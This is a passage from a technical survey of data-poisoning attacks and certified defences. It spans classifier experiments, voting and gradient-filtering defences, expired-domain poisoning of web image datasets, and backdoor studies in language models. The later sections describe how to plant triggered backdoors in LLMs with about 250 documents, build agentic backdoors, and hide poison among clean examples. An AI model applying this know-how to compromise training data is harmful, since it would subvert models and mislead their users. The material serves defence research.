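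The 71.50% accuracy for the second network is misleading because about 12% of the poisoned images had abnormally large pixel values. When the researchers removed these images, accuracy recovered to 85.82%. Loosening the requirement that images look real made the attack more damaging before such images were removed, but slightly less damaging afterward.

A frozen network also protects against the "unlearnable" disturbances that ruin training from scratch. When every training image carried error-minimising noise, the first classifier's accuracy fell only to 82.16%, while that of a ResNet-18 trained from random weights fell to 19.93%. Good features also helped in Suya and colleagues' truck-and-ship experiment, where the poisoned features had to stay within the clean data's range. The experiment with directly inserted features suggests that much of this protection depends on restricting the poisoned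 features in this way.

### Resistant networks or unfinished searches

Most poisoning attacks on neural networks have small effects, and two explanations are plausible. A large network may be flexible enough to fit the poison without changing its predictions on other inputs. Alternatively, much stronger poison may exist that attackers haven't found yet.

Experiments with wrong labels support the first explanation. Lu and colleagues flipped MNIST labels from y to 10 − y, so that a 3 became a 7. With 3% mislabelled images, accuracy fell by only 0.05 points for the fully connected network and 0.01 for the convolutional one. The training set still contained about 33 correctly labelled 3s for every one labelled "7", so the test shows that the networks tolerate a small minority of wrong labels but is weak evidence about optimised poison. They also report losses of only 0.1 and 0.07 points with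 one mislabelled image for every clean one. That result is harder to explain, because under the same rule about as many 3s would be labelled "7" as "3", and the training data would give no basis for learning the right answer.

The history of the attacks favours the second explanation. Over six years, the damage to the same convolutional network, on the same dataset and at the same poisoning ratio, grew from 0.1 to 9.6 points, or to 5.9 when the poisoned images had to have valid pixel values. Most of the resistance seen in 2017 therefore came from the weakness of the search. The damage may not keep growing, though. The experiments on frozen networks suggest that the remaining difficulty lies in finding valid images with the right features, and such images may not exist.

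The attacker can help separate these explanations by measuring how nearly the gradients cancel before the owner retrains. If they cancel almost completely and the retrained network is still accurate, the network has learned to accommodate the poison. If they don't cancel, either the search has failed or no valid poison can reach that target. Lu and colleagues found that the gradients did not cancel when the budget was below τ, as the theory predicts, but a failure to cancel above τ would be harder to interpret.

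Retraining from many random starts would show whether the damage depends on which weights training happens to reach. If it does, an attacker might do better by aiming for a flat region of the loss, where models with similar weights are about equally bad, so that retraining doesn't have to reach one exact set of weights. A large gain from this would be further evidence that the earlier searches limited the damage.

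Evidence that neural networks really resist poisoning would have to cover attacks that nobody has tried. A researcher could calculate the minimum ratio for many damaging models while allowing only valid images, as in the last column of the one-parameter table. If every model with, say, 10% error on MNIST needed more than 3% poison, no attack using valid images could cause that much error with 3% poison. The 2023 threshold doesn't settle this, because it puts no limits on input values and is calculated separately for each target model.

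## Training methods that tolerate undetected poison

An owner who can't find the poison can still limit its influence. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data among many small models and has them vote on each answer. Levine and Feizi proved that on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, the vote would still label at least half of the test images correctly after an attacker added or removed any 509 training images. On CIFAR-10, the same guarantee held for only nine added or removed images.

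### Voting across separate parts of the data

The method has three steps:

1. Calculate a number from each training example by a fixed formula, or hash, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, return the one with the lower class number.

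The hash depends only on the example itself, so an added point changes only one part. The models must also be trained independently. Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part before training, fixed the random seed for each model, and separately calculated each part's constants for standardising pixel values. If the constants had come from the whole dataset, one added image could have affected every model.

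Suppose the winning label has A votes and the runner-up has B. An attacker who adds r points changes at most r models. At worst, every one of those models switches from the winner to the runner-up, which leaves A − r votes against B + r. The answer therefore can't change as long as

r < (A − B) / 2.

Suppose 250 models vote 150 to 90, with the other ten votes scattered. Each added point affects only one model, so it can close the gap of 60 by at most 2. After 29 points, the winner still leads by at least 121 to 119. With 30 points, the attacker can force a tie at 120, and the answer then depends on which label has the lower class number.

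The proof holds even if the attacker knows the hash, sends each point to whichever part is most useful, and makes the affected models return any label they choose. It also covers removing genuine examples, since each removal changes one part too. Altering an example counts as two changes because the new version may belong to a different part.

The owner can use the result without having clean data, which the 2017 bound on the average loss requires. The proof compares any two training sets that differ by r points, so it applies whether the owner starts from the clean set or the poisoned one. If models trained on a possibly poisoned set vote 150 to 90, and the set contains at most 29 poisoned points, then models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the majority can be wrong even without an attack. According to *On Practical Aspects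 of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoor attacks, provided that the trigger doesn't fool the models when the training data are clean.

### The cost in accuracy

Levine and Feizi report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote is guaranteed to label correctly under any attack of a given size. The table shows the attack size at which this share falls to half. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column gives the total training time for all the models on a single graphics processor, although the owner could train them in parallel.

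| Data | Models | Average images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated on half the test images | Total training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
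| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5 hours |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |

The undefended networks in Lu and colleagues' experiments reached about 99% accuracy on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Compared with those figures, voting lowers accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points on MNIST and by 25 or more on CIFAR-10, but the gap is only a rough guide because the networks had different designs.

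With more models, the gap in the vote can be larger, but each model has less data to learn from. On MNIST, a model trained on 20 images is right half the time, and 3,000 such models voting together are right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 weakens each model so much that the certificate shrinks.

Nine images are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The attacks on neural networks in the previous section added 3%, or 1,500 images. Even a unanimous vote of k models can tolerate at most about k/2 added points, so certifying against 1,500 images would take at least 3,000 models with fewer than 17 images each. The vote may well survive attacks far larger than nine images, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

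The guarantee improves greatly if the owner trusts the images and doubts only the labels. Every model can then learn features from the whole unlabelled dataset and use the labels from its own part just for the final step. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version reached 89.0% accuracy, and its predictions on half the test images were guaranteed to withstand 392 flipped training labels. It gives no protection against an attacker who submits new images, and random label flips do little harm to these networks even without it.

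The most extreme result concerns the 1s and 7s, the digit pair that resisted poisoning in earlier experiments. Levine and Feizi grouped the unlabelled images into two clusters and gave each of 13,007 models a single label. The classes are so far apart that each model needed its label only to identify which cluster contained the 1s. The models' vote had 95.5% accuracy and could tolerate 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the total.

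### One prediction at a time

Certified accuracy allows the attacker to spend the whole budget afresh on every test image. An indiscriminate attacker has to spoil many predictions with the same points, so the real damage may be much smaller than the certificate allows. Five models and five test inputs are enough to show the difference:

| Input | Models that answer correctly |
| --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
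| B | 2, 3, 4 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 |
| D | 4, 5, 1 |
| E | 5, 1, 2 |

Every input has a majority of three to two, so a single added point could change the answer on any one of them. The certified accuracy against one point is therefore 0%. But the point can corrupt only one model, and each model is right on exactly three of the five inputs, so no single point can bring the accuracy below 40%. If it corrupts model 3, for example, the vote fails on A, B and C but stays correct on D and E.

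The certificate is also conservative because it assumes that one added image can make a model trained on 1,000 others in the same part return any label the attacker chooses, on any input.

A collective certificate counts how many predictions the same set of points could spoil at once. To calculate it exactly, the owner must find the group of models whose corruption does the most harm, and there are more than 10³⁷ ways to choose 29 models out of 250. *Abstract Gradient Training* notes that collective certificates are tighter than individual ones but take more computation, and its experiments use individual certificates too.

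*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) tightens the individual certificate by using each part more than once. Suppose the owner divides the data into 500 parts instead of 250 and trains 500 models on two parts each. The owner has to train twice as many models, but each has as much data as before. An added point reaches two models out of 500, the same proportion as one out of 250. It can close the gap by 4 only if both models vote for the winner. If one already votes for the runner-up, the gap closes by only 2, and the certificate can take this into account. The method raised the certified share of test images by up to 3.05% on MNIST, 3.87% on CIFAR-10 and 4.77% on GTSRB.

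### How much poison a task can tolerate

The small certificate on CIFAR-10 could reflect a weak method or a limit that no method can pass. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit that depends on how much clean data the task requires. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which any reasonable training method gets that input right with some fixed probability. The conjecture is that, in a training set of size N, an attacker can reduce every method to guessing on that input by changing about N/n examples. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and may both add and remove examples. The conjecture does not specify the constant factor in the N/n estimate.

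The simplest case is pure memorisation. Suppose there are 100 equally common inputs with unrelated labels. A learner has to see an input to know its label, so it needs roughly 100 examples. A set of 10,000 examples contains about 100 copies of each input, and an attacker who rewrites all the copies of one input leaves the learner with no information about that input's label. Here N/n is 10,000/100, or 100.

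Wang and colleagues also give a more general argument. Suppose two data distributions give the test input different correct labels, and let δ be the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the distributions apart. An attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing, on average, a fraction δ of the training examples. In the simplified version of Kearns and Li's proof, the two rules differ only on an input that makes up 3% of the population, so δ is 0.03. The learner therefore needs about 33 examples, and an attacker who changes 3% of the data can hide which rule is true.

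Telling two distributions apart can take far more than 1/δ examples, however, and the conjecture then seems to fail. Suppose an input is labeled "+" 55% of the time and "−" 45% of the time. A learner needs about 270 examples to identify the more common label with 95% confidence, so in a set of 100,000 the conjectured limit is about 370 changes. But "+" leads by 10,000 labels, and an attacker has to overcome that whole lead to change a simple majority count. With a 51–49 split, the limit falls to about 15 changes, while the lead is still 2,000. The ratio of the lead to the limit keeps growing as the split gets closer, so no constant factor can account for it, and the conjecture seems to require labels with little noise.

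Where it does hold, voting is close to the best possible defence. An owner whose training method needs n examples can train N/n models that are mostly right, and the vote then tolerates a fixed fraction of N/n changes. Further progress would require training methods that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this with AutoAugment, a ready-made set of image distortions that gives each model more varied examples. The individual models reached the same accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on GTSRB, so the owner could divide the data into more parts. At similar certified accuracy, the number of tolerated changes roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB. Training took 600 to 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200. Doubling a tolerance of nine images still gives less than 0.04% of CIFAR-10.

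A nearest-neighbour defence seemed to beat voting when low clean accuracy was acceptable. Wang and colleagues traced the advantage to its image features, which reduce the need for training data. When they built the voting models from nearest neighbours on the same features, voting became about as robust.

The conjecture treats each test input separately, as the voting certificate does. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that inputs differ in difficulty (a handwritten 1 takes fewer examples to learn than an 8) and that separate limits are easy to combine into statistics for a whole dataset. Suya and colleagues reply that these statistics may overestimate what an indiscriminate attacker can do, because the points that spoil one prediction may not affect another. An average of the separate limits describes how vulnerable typical inputs are, but it doesn't show how many inputs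 the same poison would cause the classifier to get wrong.

### Judging all the gradients together

Voting accepts the poison and limits its reach. Sever, the filter that Diakonikolas and colleagues tested on Enron, keeps a single model and removes points according to their joint effect on training:

1. Train the model as usual.
2. Calculate the gradient of each example's loss at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
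3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's length along that direction.
5. If the total score is above a threshold, draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, discard every example that reaches it, and return to step 1. Otherwise, keep the model.

Gradients let Sever find the poison in the one-parameter classifier that defeated the loss filter. With 30 poisoned points at −40 among 1,000 clean ones, training ends at θ = −0.025, where the gradients must sum to zero. Each clean point contributes −1, so the poisoned points must contribute +1,000 in total, or about 33.3 each. Squaring these gradients gives a score of 1 for each clean point and about 1,111 for each poisoned one. Sever removes all the poison in the first round, and its random cut-off spares the clean points more than 999 times in 1,000.

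The same reasoning applies in many dimensions. Let g be the average clean gradient at the trained model, and let ε be the poison's share of the data. The clean and poisoned gradients cancel at the trained model, so the average poisoned gradient has to be about −g/ε. The poisoned points alone then add about ‖g‖²/ε to the gradient variance in the direction of g. Suppose clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in any direction. Sever stops only when the remaining variance is no more than a constant times σ², so ‖g‖ can then be at most about σ√ε. This means the clean loss has almost no slope at the trained model, even if some poison remains.

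Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that even if the attacker replaces a share ε of the data, Sever finds a point where the clean loss has a small slope with probability at least 9/10. The limit on the slope doesn't grow with the number of parameters, whereas the error of most simple methods does. The limit does grow with the square root of ε, so four times as much poison doubles it. If the loss is convex, a small slope also means that the clean loss is close to its minimum, but this isn't guaranteed for a neural network.

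The guarantee requires the clean gradients to have limited variance for every setting of the parameters, and an average close to that of the whole population. Both conditions hold with high probability if there are enough examples relative to the number of parameters. Enron has more features than training examples, so the theorem offers little assurance there, and the 7.34% error that Sever achieved with 1% poison should be treated as an experimental result. The theorem also contains unspecified constants and does not give a figure for the test error.

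In a second experiment, Diakonikolas and colleagues used linear regression to predict how strongly drug candidates act on a protein. Without poison, the mean squared error was 1.23. When 10% of the data was corrupted, it was 1.42 with Sever and between 1.51 and 2.33 with the other defences. Sever's margin over the best alternative was much smaller than on Enron. Each round of Sever also requires the owner to retrain the model and analyse one gradient per example. For 60,000 images and a network with a million weights, storing the gradients in full would take 240 gigabytes.

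### Trimming the loss

Another approach removes points as part of the training objective. With n clean and m poisoned points, the owner looks for the model with the lowest total loss on the n points it fits best, ignoring the other m. The ignored points depend on the model being considered, so this differs from training once and then discarding the points with the highest loss.

If the owner could find the exact minimum, the result would be strong. The clean model θ_c achieves a total of at most S(θ_c), its loss on the n clean points, so the chosen model does at least as well. At most m of the points it keeps are poisoned, which means that it ignores at most m clean ones. Each clean point that it keeps and misclassifies has a hinge loss of at least 1, so there are no more than S(θ_c) of these. Leaving aside the penalty on large parameters, its error on the clean training data is therefore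 at most

L(θ_c) + ε,

where L(θ_c) is the clean model's average loss and ε is m/n. With an average loss of 0.03 and 3% poison, the limit is 6%. How far out the attacker places the points no longer matters, whereas the limit that Suya and colleagues calculated for an unfiltered SVM grows with that distance.

The minimum is hard to find because the owner has to choose the points and fit the model at the same time. The usual shortcut alternates between fitting a model and keeping the points it fits best. In the one-parameter example, this shortcut starts at θ = −0.025, drops 30 clean points and trains again. The remaining 970 clean points pull θ upwards with a force of 970, but the poison can pull it down with a force of up to 1,200, so the model stays where it is. Its trimmed loss is 994, although the loss would be zero at θ = 1. The TRIM filter for regression, which failed in the artificial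 example described earlier, alternates in the same way.

The owner can solve the problem in this example by starting from θ = 1, fitted to a few trusted examples. Every poisoned point then has a loss of 41, and the shortcut drops them all at once. The owner also has to trim at least as many points as the attacker added, without knowing that number.

### Bounding an ordinary training run

Newer methods leave the training procedure unchanged and calculate how much poison could affect the result. *Abstract Gradient Training*, from November 2025, tracks a range of possible values for every parameter during training. At each step, the method bounds the gradient of every example, assumes the most harmful changes the attacker could make, and widens the ranges accordingly. After the last step, it checks whether every model within the final ranges classifies a test input the same way.

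In the one-parameter example, the classifier starts at θ = 0 and trains on 100 examples at −1 and +1, using all of them in every step, with a step size of 0.1. The attacker may replace three examples with any points between −1 and +1. Each clean example's gradient is −1 and each replacement's gradient lies between −1 and +1, so the average gradient lies between −1 and −0.94. After one step, θ is between 0.094 and 0.1, and after ten steps it is between 0.94 and 1. All these values are positive, so no choice of three replacements can cause an error on the clean inputs.

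The ranges become too wide when a model has many parameters, because the method assumes the worst case for each weight separately. The three replacements that most raise one weight are unlikely to be the same three that most lower another. The error then accumulates over the training steps. In one test, the researchers trained a 10-parameter SVM on 128 points from two interlocking half-moon shapes and allowed the attacker to flip one label. They compared simple range arithmetic with mixed-integer programming, which describes training as a set of equations and yes-or-no choices and uses a general-purpose solver to find the extreme values.

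| Method | Combined width of the parameter ranges | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| range arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| simplified linear equations, all 14 steps together | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
| exact equations, one step at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| exact equations, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

For a single flip, the owner could get the answer by retraining the model 128 times. The researchers did this as a check and found that each end of every exact range matched the result of some flip.

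Only the fast version has been practical for larger models, and it typically adds less than the time of one ordinary training run. It covers small changes to examples, removals and complete replacements. On household electricity data, it gave useful bounds on the error of a network with 50 hidden units, even when the attacker could slightly alter every training example. In a test on retinal scans, the researchers trained a small convolutional network on trusted images, then retrained only its last layer on data that might contain poison. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel 600 of the 3,000 new-class images in each batch.

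The researchers found that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data, and that the bounds are weaker for tasks with more than two classes. For label flips on MNIST, they reduced each image to 32 features, and voting still certified more images than the new method at every attack size. The new method took a few seconds, whereas they estimated that an ensemble of 3,000 models would take 20 hours. Levine and Feizi's figure of 0.16 minutes per model implies about eight hours, plus the time to learn the shared features.

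### Exact answers for very small models

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, February 2026) removed the remaining slack in the bound on an attack's damage by putting the attacker's changes, every training step and the test predictions into a single mixed-integer program. Any solution is an attack that would work. The solver also maintains an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the best attack found reaches that limit, the owner knows the worst possible damage and has an example of an attack that causes it.

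All the tests used a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples, with a time limit of one hour per problem. On 100 half-moon points, the solver could prove it had found the worst attack when at most five labels were flipped. With six or more, it ran out of time and returned a valid upper bound that might be too high. Earlier methods, including range arithmetic, certified no test points on datasets this small.

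On the Iris flower measurements, the attacker could replace eight of 80 examples with arbitrary ones. Tighter equations lowered the upper limit on an attack's effect faster but did little to help find better attacks. A separate search, which repeatedly retrained the model on a graphics processor, found strong attacks quickly. For label flips, such a search can also identify the strongest attack with certainty by trying every combination, but only up to about four flips, because there are 3.9 million ways to choose four labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

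In a third test, the attacker could shift 50 of the 320 target values in a diabetes dataset by up to 0.5 and aimed to keep the training loss high throughout the run. The best attack made the loss swing up and down, so training never settled. An attacker who aimed only for a bad final model would have no reason to look for this pattern.

Both the exact method and *Abstract Gradient Training* assume a fixed starting point and a fixed order of examples, so each certificate applies to one random seed. They also assume that each poisoned example takes the place of a genuine one. An attacker who adds examples instead may change how the owner's software divides the data into batches, which the certificate doesn't directly cover. Voting avoids this problem because its proof allows an affected model to change in any way.

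The exact method needs a copy of every parameter for every training step. The SVM on the half-moon data, with ten parameters and 14 steps, needs 140 copies, and a network with a million weights and 10,000 steps would need ten billion.

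## Poison in data collected from the open web

The attacks and certificates described so far assume the attacker controls a given share of the data. Whether an outsider could control that much depends on how the owner collects the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined this for ten large image datasets and for Wikipedia. They found that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 408 million captioned images. That share, about 41,000 images, is enough for some backdoor and targeted attacks, but most experiments on raising general error use 3%, which is 300 times as much.

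### How much an outsider can supply

Maintainers of large image datasets often publish only a list of web addresses and captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright keep them from distributing the images. Each user downloads the images from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names expire, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and later users see different content at the same address. The buyer can't change the captions, which are fixed in the list, or affect copies that users have already downloaded.

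The paper gives two ranges for the minimum share of a dataset's images that $1,000 would buy. Across datasets, the range is 0.02% to 0.79% in the text and 0.01% to 0.61% in the table, which also covers three datasets from 2023. The percentages below come from the paper's table, and the last column shows each one multiplied by the size of its dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
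| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, so an attacker who buys those domains can control a larger share of the images. But newer datasets are so much bigger that a smaller share contains far more images. Only the three oldest datasets in the study, all collections of faces, had more than 3% of their images on expired domains. For most of the datasets, then, an attacker who needs to control 3% of the data could not do so even with unlimited money for expired domains.

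The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and recorded the requests, without serving any pictures, to find out whether anyone still downloaded the lists. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match images to text. An attacker could have controlled those images for $1,000. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time, and a version that made a safety filter flag a harmless image worked more than 90% of the time. Both attacks were targeted, and the researchers did not test their effect on the model's general error.

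Volunteers often reverse malicious edits to Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and an edit made shortly before a snapshot stays in it even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot versions of 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and expect that limits on editing rates and bans on offending addresses would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

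The effect on a training set also depends on how much of it comes from Wikipedia. English Wikipedia supplied 1.5% of the Pile, a large text collection, so poisoning 6.5% of its articles would affect about 0.1% of the Pile if those articles were of average length. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, so the same edits would have affected about 5% of those words.

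### What dataset keepers changed

The researchers told the maintainers of all ten image datasets about the problem and suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture. A hash is a short code that changes if the file does, so users can discard pictures that no longer match. Six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, now publish hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to the most widely used download tool.

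Checking pictures against their original hashes discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million original pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, so requiring exact matches would discard about 62% of those still online. A hash that tolerates such changes would keep these pictures, but an attacker could design poison to pass it. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper still came without hashes. Even an exact hash only shows that a picture hasn't changed since the maintainer collected it, so it can't detect poison that was already there.

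For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested adding articles to each snapshot in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release while trusted editors corrected it. They estimated that lengthening the review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither remedy is easy to apply to a general web crawl, which has no trusted original and no editor responsible for every page.

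### The 250-document experiment

Language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, train on far more data than the classifiers discussed so far. Earlier poisoning experiments on them assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is a huge amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents could be enough. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

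The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text to separate the effect of model size from that of data size. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

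The poison was meant to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers gave each model the openings of 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would be choosing among at each step, so random text has a high value. The researchers counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 with the trigger.

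The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, a small share of the training data, as the table shows.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
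| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest dataset would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. In the charts Anthropic published with its own account of the work, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 for the smallest model and by 400 to 520 for the other three. The smallest model also learned the backdoor later in training than the others. With 500 documents, all four models learned it at nearly the same point.

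Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poison making up 0.1% to 5% of the examples. At every rate, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, but packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, however many examples each step contains.

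The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch languages more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. The researchers fitted a formula in which the number required grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it rises by only about 17% between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. They caution that other formulas could fit the same range, so this one is a poor basis for predictions about much larger datasets.

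### How far the backdoor result carries

The experiments use models of up to 13 billion parameters and cover simple behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that even the largest of these models is much smaller than the leading ones, and that producing gibberish is much simpler than secretly sending out a user's data.

A harder backdoor needed more poison than the gibberish one. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments on a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens and tested after further training meant to make it useful. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20% to 24% of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, and 50,000 documents did no better.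 These figures come from a single random seed, and they don't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed would grow with the amount of clean data.

Later training can also remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their language-switching models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. They didn't run this test on the gibberish backdoor, though earlier work had found that it could survive such training.

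Adding clean data can make a backdoor more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisoned examples that failed when a model trained on them alone but worked reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. On their own, the poisoned examples leave it unclear which feature goes with the bad behaviour. The clean examples share every feature except the trigger, so the model can learn to link the bad behaviour to the trigger. A filter that checks each example separately would miss this effect.

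### Why a fixed count does not raise error in general

The 250-document result concerns inputs that contain a trigger, which clean data rarely include. On seven standard tests, the backdoored 6.9-billion-parameter model scored within one percentage point of the original. Indiscriminate poisoning has to change the model's answers on ordinary inputs, where every clean example counteracts the poison.

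Adding one feature to the one-parameter classifier from earlier sections shows the difference. Each input has an ordinary feature s, which is −1 or +1 and matches the correct label, and a feature t, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The classifier returns the sign of θs + φt and is trained with the hinge loss. Every clean example has t = 0, so the clean data do not affect φ.

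The attacker adds a single example with s = +1 and t = 1, labelled "−". Training can bring the total loss to zero, for instance with θ = 1 and φ = −2. Every zero-loss solution labels all clean inputs correctly and assigns "−" to every input that contains the trigger. One poisoned example is therefore enough to plant the backdoor, regardless of the number of clean examples.

To reverse the classifier's answers on clean inputs, the attacker needs enough poison to outweigh the clean data. As before, one poisoned point at −40 offsets 40 clean examples.

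| Clean examples | Poison needed for the backdoor | Poison needed to reverse clean answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | more than 25 |
| 100,000 | 1 | more than 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | more than 25,000 |

The last column is always the same share, 2.5%.

Even for a backdoor, whether a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough as the dataset grows depends on how the owner trains the model. Suppose the owner minimises the average loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)(θ² + φ²). The penalty pulls φ towards zero, and adding clean examples to the average weakens the poison's opposing effect. The attacker then needs more than about λn poisoned examples. With λ = 0.001, that is more than about one in a dataset of 1,000 and more than about 1,000 in a dataset of a million. Theory therefore doesn't guarantee the constant number seen in the language-model experiments, which is an observation about certain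 models and training methods.

The general quality of a language model does seem to depend on the poisoned share of its training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of poisoned and clean models and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They used larger shares than the backdoor studies and didn't compare fixed counts with fixed shares. But if a is positive, the formula implies that a fixed number of poisoned documents raises perplexity less as the clean data grow.

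Halder and colleagues also proved that a should equal 2 for a smooth loss with a single well-defined best fit. A small share of poison moves the fitted parameters in proportion to ε. The clean loss is flat at the best fit, so it rises only with the square of that movement. In the one-parameter regression model used earlier, if all points are at x = 1, with clean points labeled +1 and poisoned points labeled −1, the poison shifts θ by about 2ε and adds about 2ε² to the clean loss. With the same number of poisoned points and ten times the clean data, the added loss falls to about a hundredth. The exponents measured in language models weren't whole numbers, which the researchers attribute to rare examples that carry much of the useful information.

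### Valid samples with false labels

Labelling files carefully by hand would keep the labels out of an attacker's control, but developers of malware detectors have too many files to do this, so they often take labels from antivirus programs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that an attacker can exploit this. Antivirus programs often look for specific patterns, while detectors based on machine learning analyse a file more broadly. A small change to a file can therefore flip its antivirus label while barely changing the features the detector uses.

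The researchers used 13 antivirus programs to label the training data for eight detectors, and tried to make the detectors misclassify 30 malicious and 30 harmless files. With poison amounting to 0.06% of the training data per target, the detectors misclassified 92.08% of the targets on average. Under the strongest of six defences, the average was still 82.14%. The poisoned samples were program files labelled by a source the detector's owner trusted, so the owner couldn't reject them as impossible inputs or find the error by checking the labels against that source.

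This targeted attack left general performance almost unchanged. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. The poisoning budget applies to each target separately. If the budgets simply added up, attacking 50 targets would mean poisoning 3% of the training data, and the detector would still classify most other files correctly.

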